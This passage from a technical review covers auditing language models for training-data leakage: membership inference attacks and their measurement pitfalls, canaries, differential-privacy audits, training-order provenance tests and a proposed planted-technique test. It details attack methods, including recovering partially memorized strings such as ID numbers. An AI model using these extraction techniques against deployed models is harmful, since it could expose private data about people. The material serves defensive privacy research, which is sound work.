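Splitting the data at random and then cleaning only one part causes a subtler problem. One benchmark, MIMIR, removed non-members that overlapped with the training data but didn't compare non-members with each other. Two near-identical documents could therefore both stay among the non-members, whereas one would be removed from the training set, which its creators had already deduplicated. The two groups then differ in ways unrelated to the model. According to Wang and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on parts of this benchmark with another classifier that only counted words.

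When researchers removed such differences, the attacks that need little compute mostly failed. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found AUCs close to 0.5 in most cases. They attributed this to the models training for about one pass on an enormous collection, which left little trace of each document, and to non-members often sharing long stretches of text with members.

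Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a cleaner split. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so the documents a model has already processed come from the same distribution as those still to come. The researchers used Pythia, a model family with public training data and checkpoints, at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. They treated documents from before that step as members and later ones as non-members. Word-count classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, as expected. Six published attacks, including the loss threshold and Min-K%, also failed. On models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. This test would have missed a very weak signal, such as an AUC of 0.52. It might also have missed a strong signal confined to a few kinds of text, such as code, where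 earlier work had found some attacks effective.

Hayes and colleagues asked whether these attacks failed because they were weak or because there was little evidence of membership to detect. They trained more than 4,000 shadow models on web text and ran LiRA against target models of different sizes. They trained each target for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

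| Parameters of the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Both explanations are partly right. LiRA finds a signal that the attacks needing less computation miss, but even with 128 shadow models its AUC stays below 0.7. The zigzag in the table is hard to interpret. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model scored 0.573 after one pass instead of 0.678. The researchers attributed the difference to a different learning rate and chance variation between runs.

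Repetition has a clearer effect. When a 44-million-parameter model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were also consistently more vulnerable when all sizes trained on the same amount of data. A large research model that makes several passes over a small archive differs from the models in the table in both size and number of passes. However, the largest model tested had about a billion parameters, and nobody has run this attack on a model as large as those developers now use for research.

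An attack with a respectable AUC can still give arbitrary answers about individual documents. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million documents, changing only their order. The AUC was about 0.75 each time. But at a false positive rate of 2 percent, the attack's verdicts across the 127 models were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips for 18.4 percent of the members. Part of this instability may reflect real differences between the models, since documents tend to leave a stronger trace when they come late in training. Either way, a developer who finds no trace of a document after one training run has learned little about whether the next run will leave one.

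### Results on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning leaves much stronger signals of membership than pretraining does. The datasets are smaller, the model often makes several passes over them, and the model from before fine-tuning is an excellent reference for comparison.

Ilić and colleagues combined these advantages with a new score. They look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top choice is wrong, because both models usually give a high probability to the tokens they get right. At each of these error positions they compute how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. They add up all the increases to get P and all the decreases to get N, and divide:

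EZ(x) = P / N

Suppose a memo has five such positions, with changes of +2.0, +1.5, +0.5, −0.4 and −0.6. Then P is 4.0, N is 1.0 and the score is 4. If the memo had not been in the training data, the researchers would expect the increases and decreases to be more balanced. The attack runs each document once through each model and needs no shadow models.

The evaluation used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, each a sequence of 128 tokens. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned for three passes on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the best earlier attack. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news stories through a small adapter, the figures were 46.7 and 15.8 percent.

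How well membership inference works depends heavily on the share of the weights that a developer trains. The table shows true positive rates, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, for ordinary fine-tuning and for LoRA adapters on another news dataset.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

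Adapters reduced leakage in all three models, but less in the larger ones. The 46.7 percent for Llama-2 on the other news dataset also came from an adapter, so using one does not guarantee low leakage.

An attack can depend heavily on its reference model. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The average AUCs were 0.902 and 0.942 with the model from before fine-tuning as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it. A developer always has that earlier model, but an outsider may not, so an audit without it could miss most of what the developer could find.

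### When members are rare

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, and a test has a true positive rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test flags about 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. The table shows this example alongside the same calculation for the two results that Ilić and colleagues report for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

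| True positive rate | False positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 66.3% | 1% | 66 | 99 | 40% |
| 14.0% | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 59% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, most of the documents that even the strong attack flags were not in the training data. A stricter threshold makes a flag more reliable, but the test then misses 86 of the 100 documents that were in the training data.

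A developer is more likely to need to check whether a filter worked. Suppose it tried to remove 100 sensitive memos before training. If all 100 are gone, the weaker test will still flag about one by chance. If 20 slipped through, the test will flag 2.8 on average, 2 from those 20 and 0.8 from the other 80. But three or more flags would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the filter had worked perfectly, so the developer can barely distinguish a perfect filter from one that let through a fifth of the memos. With 20 memos left in, the 66.3 percent test would flag about 14 on average, which would make the failure obvious.

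### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders usually can't know it. Their example is an author or a newspaper that wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on its text.

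The relevant false positive rate is the probability that the test would flag this text if the company had trained the same model without it:

false positive rate = Pr( test flags x | model trained without x )

Measuring the test's false positive rate would mean retraining the model without the text, perhaps many times. The newspaper can't do that, and it doesn't know what else was in the training data. Researchers have therefore measured how often the test flags other documents that they know were not used. This is a different quantity because it varies the document and keeps the model fixed. In an extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, half of the models trained without the text have a low loss on it by chance, but all of them have a high loss on the comparison documents. The measured false positive rate is then zero, while the true rate is 50 percent.

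Suitable comparison documents are also hard to find. Articles published after the training cutoff differ in topic and style from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the company may have last collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the articles suspected of being in the training data were in it.

Unpublished drafts can also fail as a comparison, even though they seem better because the newspaper could have published one of them instead. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A company trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt from her books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it has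 trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the books were in the training data.

The contents of a company memo also spread to other files. Colleagues quote it in chat, copy its numbers into slides and name a configuration file after it. A model trained on everything except the memo may still assign higher probability to the memo's wording and numbers than to any alternative.

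Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid these problems:

- The owner can plant a canary by hiding a random string in the text. Its rank among the alternatives then gives a valid p-value, as exposure does. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.
- The owner can watermark the text, by using a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and favoring words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favor the same words, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.
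- The owner can extract a long and unusual passage from a short prompt. A model that had never trained on the passage would almost never produce it.

The first two require planning before training. The third works on existing documents, but only on those that the model can reproduce.

### What a developer can randomize

A developer auditing its own model is in a much better position than an outsider. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an outsider's accusation from an internal audit before deployment, in which the model's owner is both attacker and judge. The owner can also decide at random what the model trains on.

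The most direct method is random inclusion. The developer tosses a coin for each of 2,000 memos, trains on those that come up heads and holds out the rest. The two groups then differ only by chance in date, topic and style, so the share of held-out memos that the test flags is an estimate of its false positive rate. The same split also supports a lower bound on ε. The drawback is that the model can't learn from the held-out memos. Holding out fewer reduces that loss but makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 held-out memos and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the estimate rests on about ten flagged memos.

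Random inclusion gives an average over memos. To judge one particular memo, the developer needs shadow models trained with and without it. This is impractical for a large pretraining run, but fine-tuning can take little compute. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned and evaluated each of their models within an hour on one graphics processor. At an hour each, 128 shadow models would take a little over five days. A research model would take longer, and smaller shadow models are a doubtful substitute because Hayes and colleagues' results varied irregularly with model size.

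Testing with twins, two versions of the same document, yields more evidence per document. The developer prepares two versions of a memo that differ only in an arbitrary detail, such as a codename or a run number, and flips a coin to choose which one to use in training. If training left no trace of the detail, the model has a 50 percent chance of assigning a higher probability to the version used in training. With 20 such pairs, the chance of it doing so for 17 or more is only about 0.1 percent. If the real codename appears elsewhere in the archive, the model could learn it from those other documents. The developer can prevent this by replacing the codename in every training document before the run starts.

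### Tests that use the training order

A developer who can't set aside any documents can still use the order in which the model trained on them, if that order was random. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test that relies on this order, because models tend to remember recent examples better than early ones. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later text.

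*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a case in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained once on a new passage. Its loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps. If this happens to every example, the most recent examples should on average have a slightly lower loss at the end of training than they otherwise would.

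The test computes the rank correlation between each example's position in training and the likelihood the model gives it. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-likelihood reduces the noise. If the suspect model has no connection with the training run, the random training order can correlate with its likelihoods only by chance, so the p-value is exact whatever the documents contain, and the auditor doesn't need to find comparable non-members.

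Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this test to more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training orders. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. A variant of the test needs only text produced by the model. The researchers repeated the last part of the training run with the data in new orders, and could then recognize the original model's output from a few hundred tokens.

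Unlike a membership test, this test shows whether a model descends from a particular training run. A developer could use it to check whether someone had built a product on its private research model. It reveals little about a single memo, because the effect is tiny and only appears over many examples. A correlation across 40,000 documents has to exceed only about 0.008 to be significant at the 5 percent level, but a correlation across the 40 memos that describe one learning-rate schedule has to exceed 0.26.

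A missing correlation with training order is also weak evidence that the model retained nothing. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that under a decaying learning rate, late canaries could leave less trace than early ones. In such a run, this effect could cancel out the model's tendency to retain recent data better.

### Partial memorization

Potts notes that an earlier study of the Pythia models found no link between training order and memorization. He thinks this is because the study counted only sequences the model reproduced exactly. In such a test, a passage the model almost reproduces counts as a failure, just like one it has forgotten altogether.

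In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) measure how close a model comes to reproducing a training passage exactly. They give the model the beginning of the passage and test it on the next n tokens. At each position, they supply the true tokens so far and check whether the model's top choice is the true next token. The number of misses is k. If the passage is "Alice's ID is 123 456 789" and the model misses only the 7, then k is 1. Under an exact-match test, the number would count as safe because the output matches only up to "123 456", but anyone who guessed the 7 could get the rest.

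They report that about 90 percent of training sequences are partially memorized in this sense, and that standard extraction tests miss them. That figure may overstate memorization, because a low k may only mean that the text is predictable. Their finding that the missing tokens are sometimes recoverable is better evidence. Their method picks the token that the target model favors most strongly compared with a reference model, rather than the most likely token. Given more than 100 tokens of a passage, it recovered some ten-token endings that had a k of 1 or 2 and that ordinary generation had missed. It needs only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide. In the Pythia family, average k fell as the models grew, and code and mathematics, which are both plentiful in a research archive, were more vulnerable than other text.

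An auditor can't use a membership test as a shortcut for finding passages that can be extracted from a model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA had most confidently identified as training data for one model and tried to extract them with a standard method. They found no correlation between a document's vulnerability to the membership test and its vulnerability to extraction.

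### The document and its content

Membership tests also assume that a document is either in the training data or not, but in an archive that boundary is blurred. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that an attack can identify a memorized group of similar records, but not which of those records the model trained on.

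Suppose the developer removes the memo about the learning-rate schedule from the training data but leaves in the minutes of a meeting where the memo's author explained the schedule. The memo is a non-member, so if a test flags it, that is a false positive, although the developer would want to know about it. If the minutes use different words from the memo, the test will probably not flag the memo, which is the correct result even though the model has still trained on the schedule.

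Randomly choosing which memos to include doesn't solve this, because minutes, slides and chat threads related to both the included and excluded memos stay in the training data. The model may therefore learn the methods in both groups about equally well, and the test would find little difference between them. That result would accurately measure how much the memos themselves added, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model had not learned the methods.

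## From test results to bounds on privacy loss

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can work. An auditor can therefore use a test's measured success to calculate a minimum value for ε.

### The definition and what it implies for a test

Let M(D) be the model that a randomized training procedure M produces from a dataset D. Let D′ be a dataset identical to D except for one record, which is present in one and absent from the other. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

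Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses this form, with one person's data as the record. When δ is 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, and at ε = 0.5 no outcome can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the record as without it. A positive δ allows an outcome's probability to exceed this limit by up to δ, which developers keep very small, often around one in 100,000.

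A membership test takes a trained model and either flags the record or doesn't. Let S be the set of all models for which it flags the record, and let D be the dataset that contains the record. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every possible test because the definition covers every set S. If δ is negligible and a test has a false positive rate of 1 percent, its true positive rate is at most 2.7 percent at ε = 1 and 54.6 percent at ε = 4.

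Rearranging the formula gives the audit's lower bound:

ε ≥ ln [ (TPR − δ) / FPR ]

Because the definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, the auditor gets a second bound, ε ≥ ln [ (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR) ]. This bound is more useful than the first when a test raises many false alarms but almost never misses a member.

Both rates are defined over repeated training runs for one fixed record, so the auditor has to train many models with the record and many without it.

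### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models on data that contains a canary and 1,000 on the same data without it. A test classifies 500 models in the first group and 10 in the second as trained on the canary. With δ close to 0, the ratio of the two rates is 50, so the point estimate of the lower bound on ε is ln 50, or about 3.9.

Some of that ratio may be luck. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, give an extreme case, in which a test detects the record once in many runs and never raises a false alarm. The estimated false positive rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, although two more runs could remove all evidence of a leak. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson limits, which give a confidence range for a rate based on a count of independent trials. In the example, the true positive rate is at least 46.9 percent with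 97.5 percent confidence, and the false positive rate is at most 1.83 percent with the same confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95 percent confidence, and they give

ε ≥ ln (0.469 / 0.0183) ≈ 3.2

This result would refute a claim that ε is 3. It would be consistent with a claim that ε is 4 but would not confirm that claim.

The number of runs also limits how high the bound can go. If the test detected the canary in all of the first 1,000 models and none of the others, the same calculation would give a bound of only 5.6, even if the procedure had no privacy protection.

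### How audits have exposed false claims

Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a training method published with open-source code and a claimed ε of 0.21. Models trained this way recognized handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy. The researchers added one mislabeled digit, with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it.

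A simple loss threshold flagged the image in 4,922 of the models trained on it (4.9 percent) and in 174 of the others (0.174 percent). With that false positive rate, the claimed ε of 0.21 would allow a true positive rate of at most about 0.22 percent. The confidence limits put ε above 2.79, with less than one chance in 10 billion of error. The auditors had chosen the image and the threshold using separate models, which they discarded to avoid biasing the result. They calculate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence.

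The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. The code clips each example's contribution to an update and adds noise in proportion to the clipping limit. The developers assumed that the program would divide each clipped contribution by the batch size, 4,096, and reduced the noise to match. But the program had already divided the contributions before clipping them, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. With an error that large, the true ε was probably far above 2.79. The developers acknowledged the mistake and began correcting the noise.

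A weak statistical method can also understate how much privacy a broken procedure loses. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) audited a training step with a claimed ε of 1.27 that clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. Every method they tried detected the violation, but all except one gave lower bounds on ε of 10 or less. The remaining method, which uses the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed members, showed that ε was above 35.

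Mistakes of this kind are still common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 violations found across 12 open-source privacy libraries. The paper's tool inspects a program while it runs, rather than attacking a trained model. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of each step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, replays the recorded outputs, and checks whether anything that should depend only on those outputs has changed. It also checks whether one record can influence a calculation more than the program assumes. These checks show the developer where a bug is, which a successful membership test can't do.

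### Auditing with a single training run

Tramèr and colleagues could train so many models because each was tiny. A developer can't train a large research model 2,000 times, so Steinke and colleagues designed an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor ranks the canaries by membership score and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can decline to guess about the rest.

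Ordinary confidence limits assume independent trials, so they don't apply to guesses about canaries that share one training run. An unusual run could make hundreds of canaries easier or harder to detect at once. Treating all the canaries as one group would give a valid but very weak bound, because the privacy guarantee for a group weakens as the group grows.

Steinke and colleagues instead rely on the independence of the coin flips. Before training, the odds that a given canary was included are 1 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, examining the model can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for someone who knows how every other coin landed. A guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

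e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 75 percent when ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. They prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach a given total than the number of heads in the same number of independent tosses of a coin with this bias. A positive δ adds a correction, which is small for reasonable settings.

Suppose the auditor guesses whether each of 1,000 canaries was in the training data and gets 750 right. With δ at 0, the lower bound on ε is about 0.98 with 95 percent confidence. If all 1,000 guesses were right, the bound would be 5.8. With only 100 canaries, even a perfect score would give a bound of 3.5.

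To test their method, Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. The audit was white-box, meaning the auditor sees the weights throughout training, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, point out that the method generally gives a bound below the true ε, even with carefully chosen settings and even for the Gaussian mechanism, which just adds normally distributed noise to a calculation.

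### How canaries interfere with one another

One reason for the shortfall is that each canary can change the scores of the others. Suppose including a canary raises its own score by 1 unit, and each of about 500 other included canaries moves that score up or down at random by 0.05 units. Together, those other canaries typically shift the score by about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1 units, which is larger than the effect the auditor is trying to detect.

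Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, explain that interference is strongest between similar canaries, because they affect the model in similar ways. If one is already in the training data, adding the other may change little. Interference could therefore be a problem for an auditor who plants hundreds of invented memos written from one template. The researchers prove for linear regression that one canary has no effect on another's loss if the two are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap in a suitably scaled space. For neural networks, they apply the same idea to the representations that the model passes to its last layer.

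The IBIS method first estimates how much each training example affects its own membership score and the scores of others. It takes the 10,000 examples with the largest effect on their own scores and selects 1,000 of them as canaries, one at a time, favoring those whose effect on their own score is large compared with the strongest interference from any canary already selected.

IBIS then adjusts the pixels of the selected images. This is a bilevel optimization problem, since evaluating a change to the canaries requires knowing what model would result from training on them. Writing s for the membership score, IBIS looks for canaries z that minimize

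Σ [ s(z, model without canaries) − s(z, model with canaries) ] + λ × Σ (overlap of each pair)²

The first sum rewards canaries whose scores rise when the model trains on them. The second penalizes similar representations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The earlier method by Boglioni and colleagues, which Dagréou and colleagues call Metagradient, retrains the model after each change to the canaries. IBIS instead updates a single model gradually as the canaries change.

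The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The models were trained without differential privacy.

| Canaries | Average true positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 5% |
| Metagradient | 15% |
| Mislabeled photographs | 22% |
| IBIS | 31% |

IBIS took 1.2 hours to make its canaries, compared with a reported 96 to 120 hours for Metagradient. Strengthening the penalty for similarity raised the true positive rate from 11 to 31 percent. But results varied widely between audits, and the worst of 15 IBIS runs reached only 17 percent. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, IBIS was barely better than simple mislabeling, at 35 percent compared with 33.

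Training many models still works better. With one optimized canary and 1,288 training runs, Dagréou and colleagues reached a true positive rate of 72 percent. That took about 170 hours on a graphics processor, while the whole IBIS audit took 1.3. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average over runs and the IBIS rate is an average over canaries. All the experiments used image models, and adapting the method to text would take further work because an optimizer can make slight changes to pixels but not to words.

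### What a low bound means

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, so a low result can mean either that the procedure leaks little or that the attack was weak. Comparing audits of models with known guarantees shows how much the attack matters. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) strengthened their audit by choosing starting weights that make one record's influence as visible as possible, which is legitimate because the privacy proof holds for any starting weights. The table also includes the language-model audit by Panda and colleagues.

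| Audit | Proven ε | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 1,000 photographs | 10 | 6.95 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, all of CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 |
| Dagréou and colleagues, IBIS canaries | 10 | 0.98 |
| Dagréou and colleagues, mislabeled photographs | 10 | 0.45 |
| Dagréou and colleagues, ordinary photographs | 10 | 0.21 |
| Steinke and colleagues, weights visible throughout training | 4 | 1.8 |
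| Panda and colleagues, fine-tuned language model | 4 | about 1 |
| Dagréou and colleagues, IBIS canaries | 4 | 0.21 |

Models and training settings differ between papers, but the three rows from Dagréou and colleagues at ε = 10 use the same setup with different canaries. A developer who used only ordinary photographs as canaries might conclude that the model leaked almost nothing, even though IBIS canaries gave a bound more than four times as high. At a proven ε of 4 or less, none of the canaries Dagréou and colleagues tested gave an average bound above 0.4, and IBIS was no better than Metagradient.

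Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about their own audit. If testing their mislabeled digit had revealed no leak, that would not have confirmed the claimed guarantee, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible record and they had tested only one.

Only a proof about the training algorithm can give an upper bound on ε, and that bound applies to a real model only if the code implements the algorithm and the proof's assumptions hold. Those assumptions can fail, as they did for the first Gboard model, so a developer needs an audit as well as a proof.

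### Exposure after private fine-tuning

Private training appears to reduce the memorization of canaries. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant descriptions and planted canaries whose endings averaged five words, each drawn at random from a list of ten. This gave about 100,000 possible endings, so exposure could be at most about 17 bits.

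When a canary appeared ten times, its estimated exposure was 17.22 bits after ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker could probably extract it. After private fine-tuning with ε = 3, average exposure was 1.32 bits, about what chance would produce. But the model's descriptions became somewhat worse, and their score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, fell from 69.5 to 61.5.

GPT-2 is a very old model, and the canaries were random common words, which may be a weak test. Panda and colleagues ran a more recent audit, which gives a lower bound on ε instead of an exposure. They found a bound of roughly 1, and an ε of 1 would allow an attacker to guess a coin flip correctly 73 percent of the time. These results suggest that private fine-tuning can make a random string very hard to recover while leaving detectable traces of text chosen to stand out.

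### What happens when many records share a secret

The guarantee covers one record, which the developer defines. For Gboard, a record was everything on one user's phone, and in many language-model experiments it is a single training example. A technique described in 200 documents isn't a record under either definition.

The definition itself shows how protection weakens. Let D₀ contain none of the documents about a technique, D₁ one of them, and so on up to D_k, which contains all k. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so under pure differential privacy each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. After k steps,

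Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

The guarantee for the whole group is therefore kε. The table shows what a test can achieve under this guarantee when ε is 0.5 per document and the false positive rate is 1 percent.

| Documents about the technique | ε for the group | Highest true positive rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.2% |
| 8 | 4 | 54.6% |
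| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 100 | more than 99.99% |

For 200 documents, the group's ε of 100 allows an outcome to be about 10⁴³ times as likely with the documents as without them, which is no limit in practice. Most of the guarantees described so far are weaker than the per-document ε of 0.5 used here. With a positive δ, the bound becomes useless for even smaller groups, because the δ terms accumulate and grow with each added document. Starting from ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group's δ exceeds 1 at 23 documents, and any procedure then satisfies the inequality. Calculations tailored to a particular kind of noise can give tighter bounds, but they would not produce a useful one for 200 documents.

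Even without a limit, the model may not have learned the technique. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the formal guarantee for ten copies of a canary was no better than ε = 30, yet average exposure stayed at the level of chance. An auditor can test this kind of protection by planting each canary several times, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for checking the security of secrets shared by small groups. But this test also gives only a lower bound, and for a large group the proof no longer gives a useful upper bound.

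A developer could try to restore the guarantee by adding more noise. To get ε = 0.5 for any group of 200 documents, each document would need an ε of 0.0025, which would take roughly 200 times as much noise. The limit would also apply to every other group of 200 documents, including those the developer wants the model to learn from. The developer could instead treat all the documents about one technique as a single record. This requires a complete list of those documents, and a developer who had such a list could leave them out of the training data.

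## Testing for a technique instead of a string

A research model can learn from a memo that training is more stable if the learning rate drops after 80 percent of the run, and can use this rule without reproducing a sentence of the memo. It might write the rule as code, explain it in French, or put the drop at the right point in a training plan. Exposure and membership scores measure how strongly a model favors particular text, so the memo's scores can be low in all three cases.

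Failing to find a sentence in the training files doesn't even rule out that the model will produce it. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment on this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although none of those exact sequences appeared in its training data.

### Four signs that a model has learned a technique

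An auditor has to decide what would count as having learned the schedule. At least four criteria are possible, and each can mislead the auditor in a different way.

| Sign | Test for the learning-rate schedule | What else could explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| The model states the technique | Ask when the learning rate should drop | It knows the rule from published work |
| The model recognizes the technique | Show four schedules and ask which is best | The right one looks the most sensible |
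| The model chooses the technique unprompted | Ask for a full training plan and look for the drop | Many people would put the drop there anyway |
| The model performs better because of the technique | Let the model run experiments on a fixed budget and compare the results | The model is better at research in general |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found this with facts, which are simpler than techniques. They planted invented biographies, each with a long random identifier, in the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models could pick a person's identifier from a list. They could also write it out when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the person's name.

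The direction of the question matters too. Wei and colleagues also planted chats between users with random usernames. When they gave a model a description of someone's interests and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34 percent of the time for chats that appeared 64 times. When they gave it the username and ten descriptions, it did little better than guessing. An auditor who asked only the second question would have missed what the model had learned.

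### A planted-technique test

A canary works because the auditor invents the secret and draws it at random. An auditor can apply the same idea to techniques. The test below is a proposal that combines parts researchers have tried separately, so its error rates are unknown.

1. The auditor invents 40 methods for problems that the model will meet in its work and checks that each one works. The methods can concern an in-house tool whose behavior the developer controls. For example, the developer could set up a data-cleaning program so that it runs twice as fast if the user sorts the files by size first.
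2. The auditor gives the 40 problems to the model before training and replaces any method that it already proposes.
3. The auditor writes 30 documents about each method, including memos, chat messages, code comments and tables of results, with no sentence in common.
4. The auditor draws 20 methods at random and adds their documents to the archive. The other 20 are controls, and their documents stay out. Because the auditor wrote everything before the draw, the planted methods can't have received more care than the controls.
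5. The developer trains the model exactly as in the real run.
6. The auditor tests the model on all 40 problems, without access to the documents or the internet. A grader who doesn't know the result of the draw records which methods the model states, recognizes and uses.

Suppose the model uses 9 of the 20 planted methods and 2 of the 20 controls. The documents then raised its use of the methods by about 35 percentage points. If training on the documents had made no difference, the model would have used the same 11 methods whichever 20 were planted, and a random draw would have put at least 9 of those 11 in the planted group only about 1.5 percent of the time. This calculation relies only on the random draw, so it holds even though all 40 methods share one training run.

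The controls must not resemble the planted methods too closely. Wei and colleagues discovered this by accident when they planted questions from a language test called ELLie. Many of its questions share a first sentence, and some controls began with the same sentence as planted questions. Models trained without any of the questions scored near zero, but models trained on the planted ones got more than half of the controls right. An auditor who compared planted questions only with those controls would have underestimated what the model had learned. On another test, in which questions come in pairs with opposite answers, the auditor would have overestimated it, because training on one question of a pair made the models worse at the other than at questions unrelated to anything planted.

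The planted documents should also make up a realistic share of the archive. Wei and colleagues inserted the same number of copies of the same text into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger collection retained less of it on nearly all the tests.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's results offer some reassurance that 600 invented documents won't harm the model. They ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8 percent of the data, with minimal effect on the model's overall performance. The methods could also affect one another. To check for this before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk propose continuing to train an existing model with the planned insertions. They found negligible interactions among their experiments, but methods for the same in-house tool are more likely to interact than ten unrelated experiments,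 so the developer would need to repeat the check.

### Facts and skills in new wordings

A planted-technique test assumes that a model can learn something from documents that never repeat a sentence. Wei and colleagues tested this with two models beyond their main experiment, in which they had planted up to 256 exact copies of each biography. For these two models, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite every copy in a different style and checked that each version still contained all the facts.

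Given the rest of a biography and a list of candidates for the missing detail, the larger model picked correctly 100 percent of the time after training on exact copies and 89 percent after training on rewritten ones. Given only the person's name, it recovered more details from rewritten biographies than from exact copies when the number of repetitions was high. The smaller model trained on rewritten biographies could not write out the details at all. Training on five drafts of a memo in different words may therefore make its sentences harder to extract but its content easier to retrieve, at least in a large enough model.

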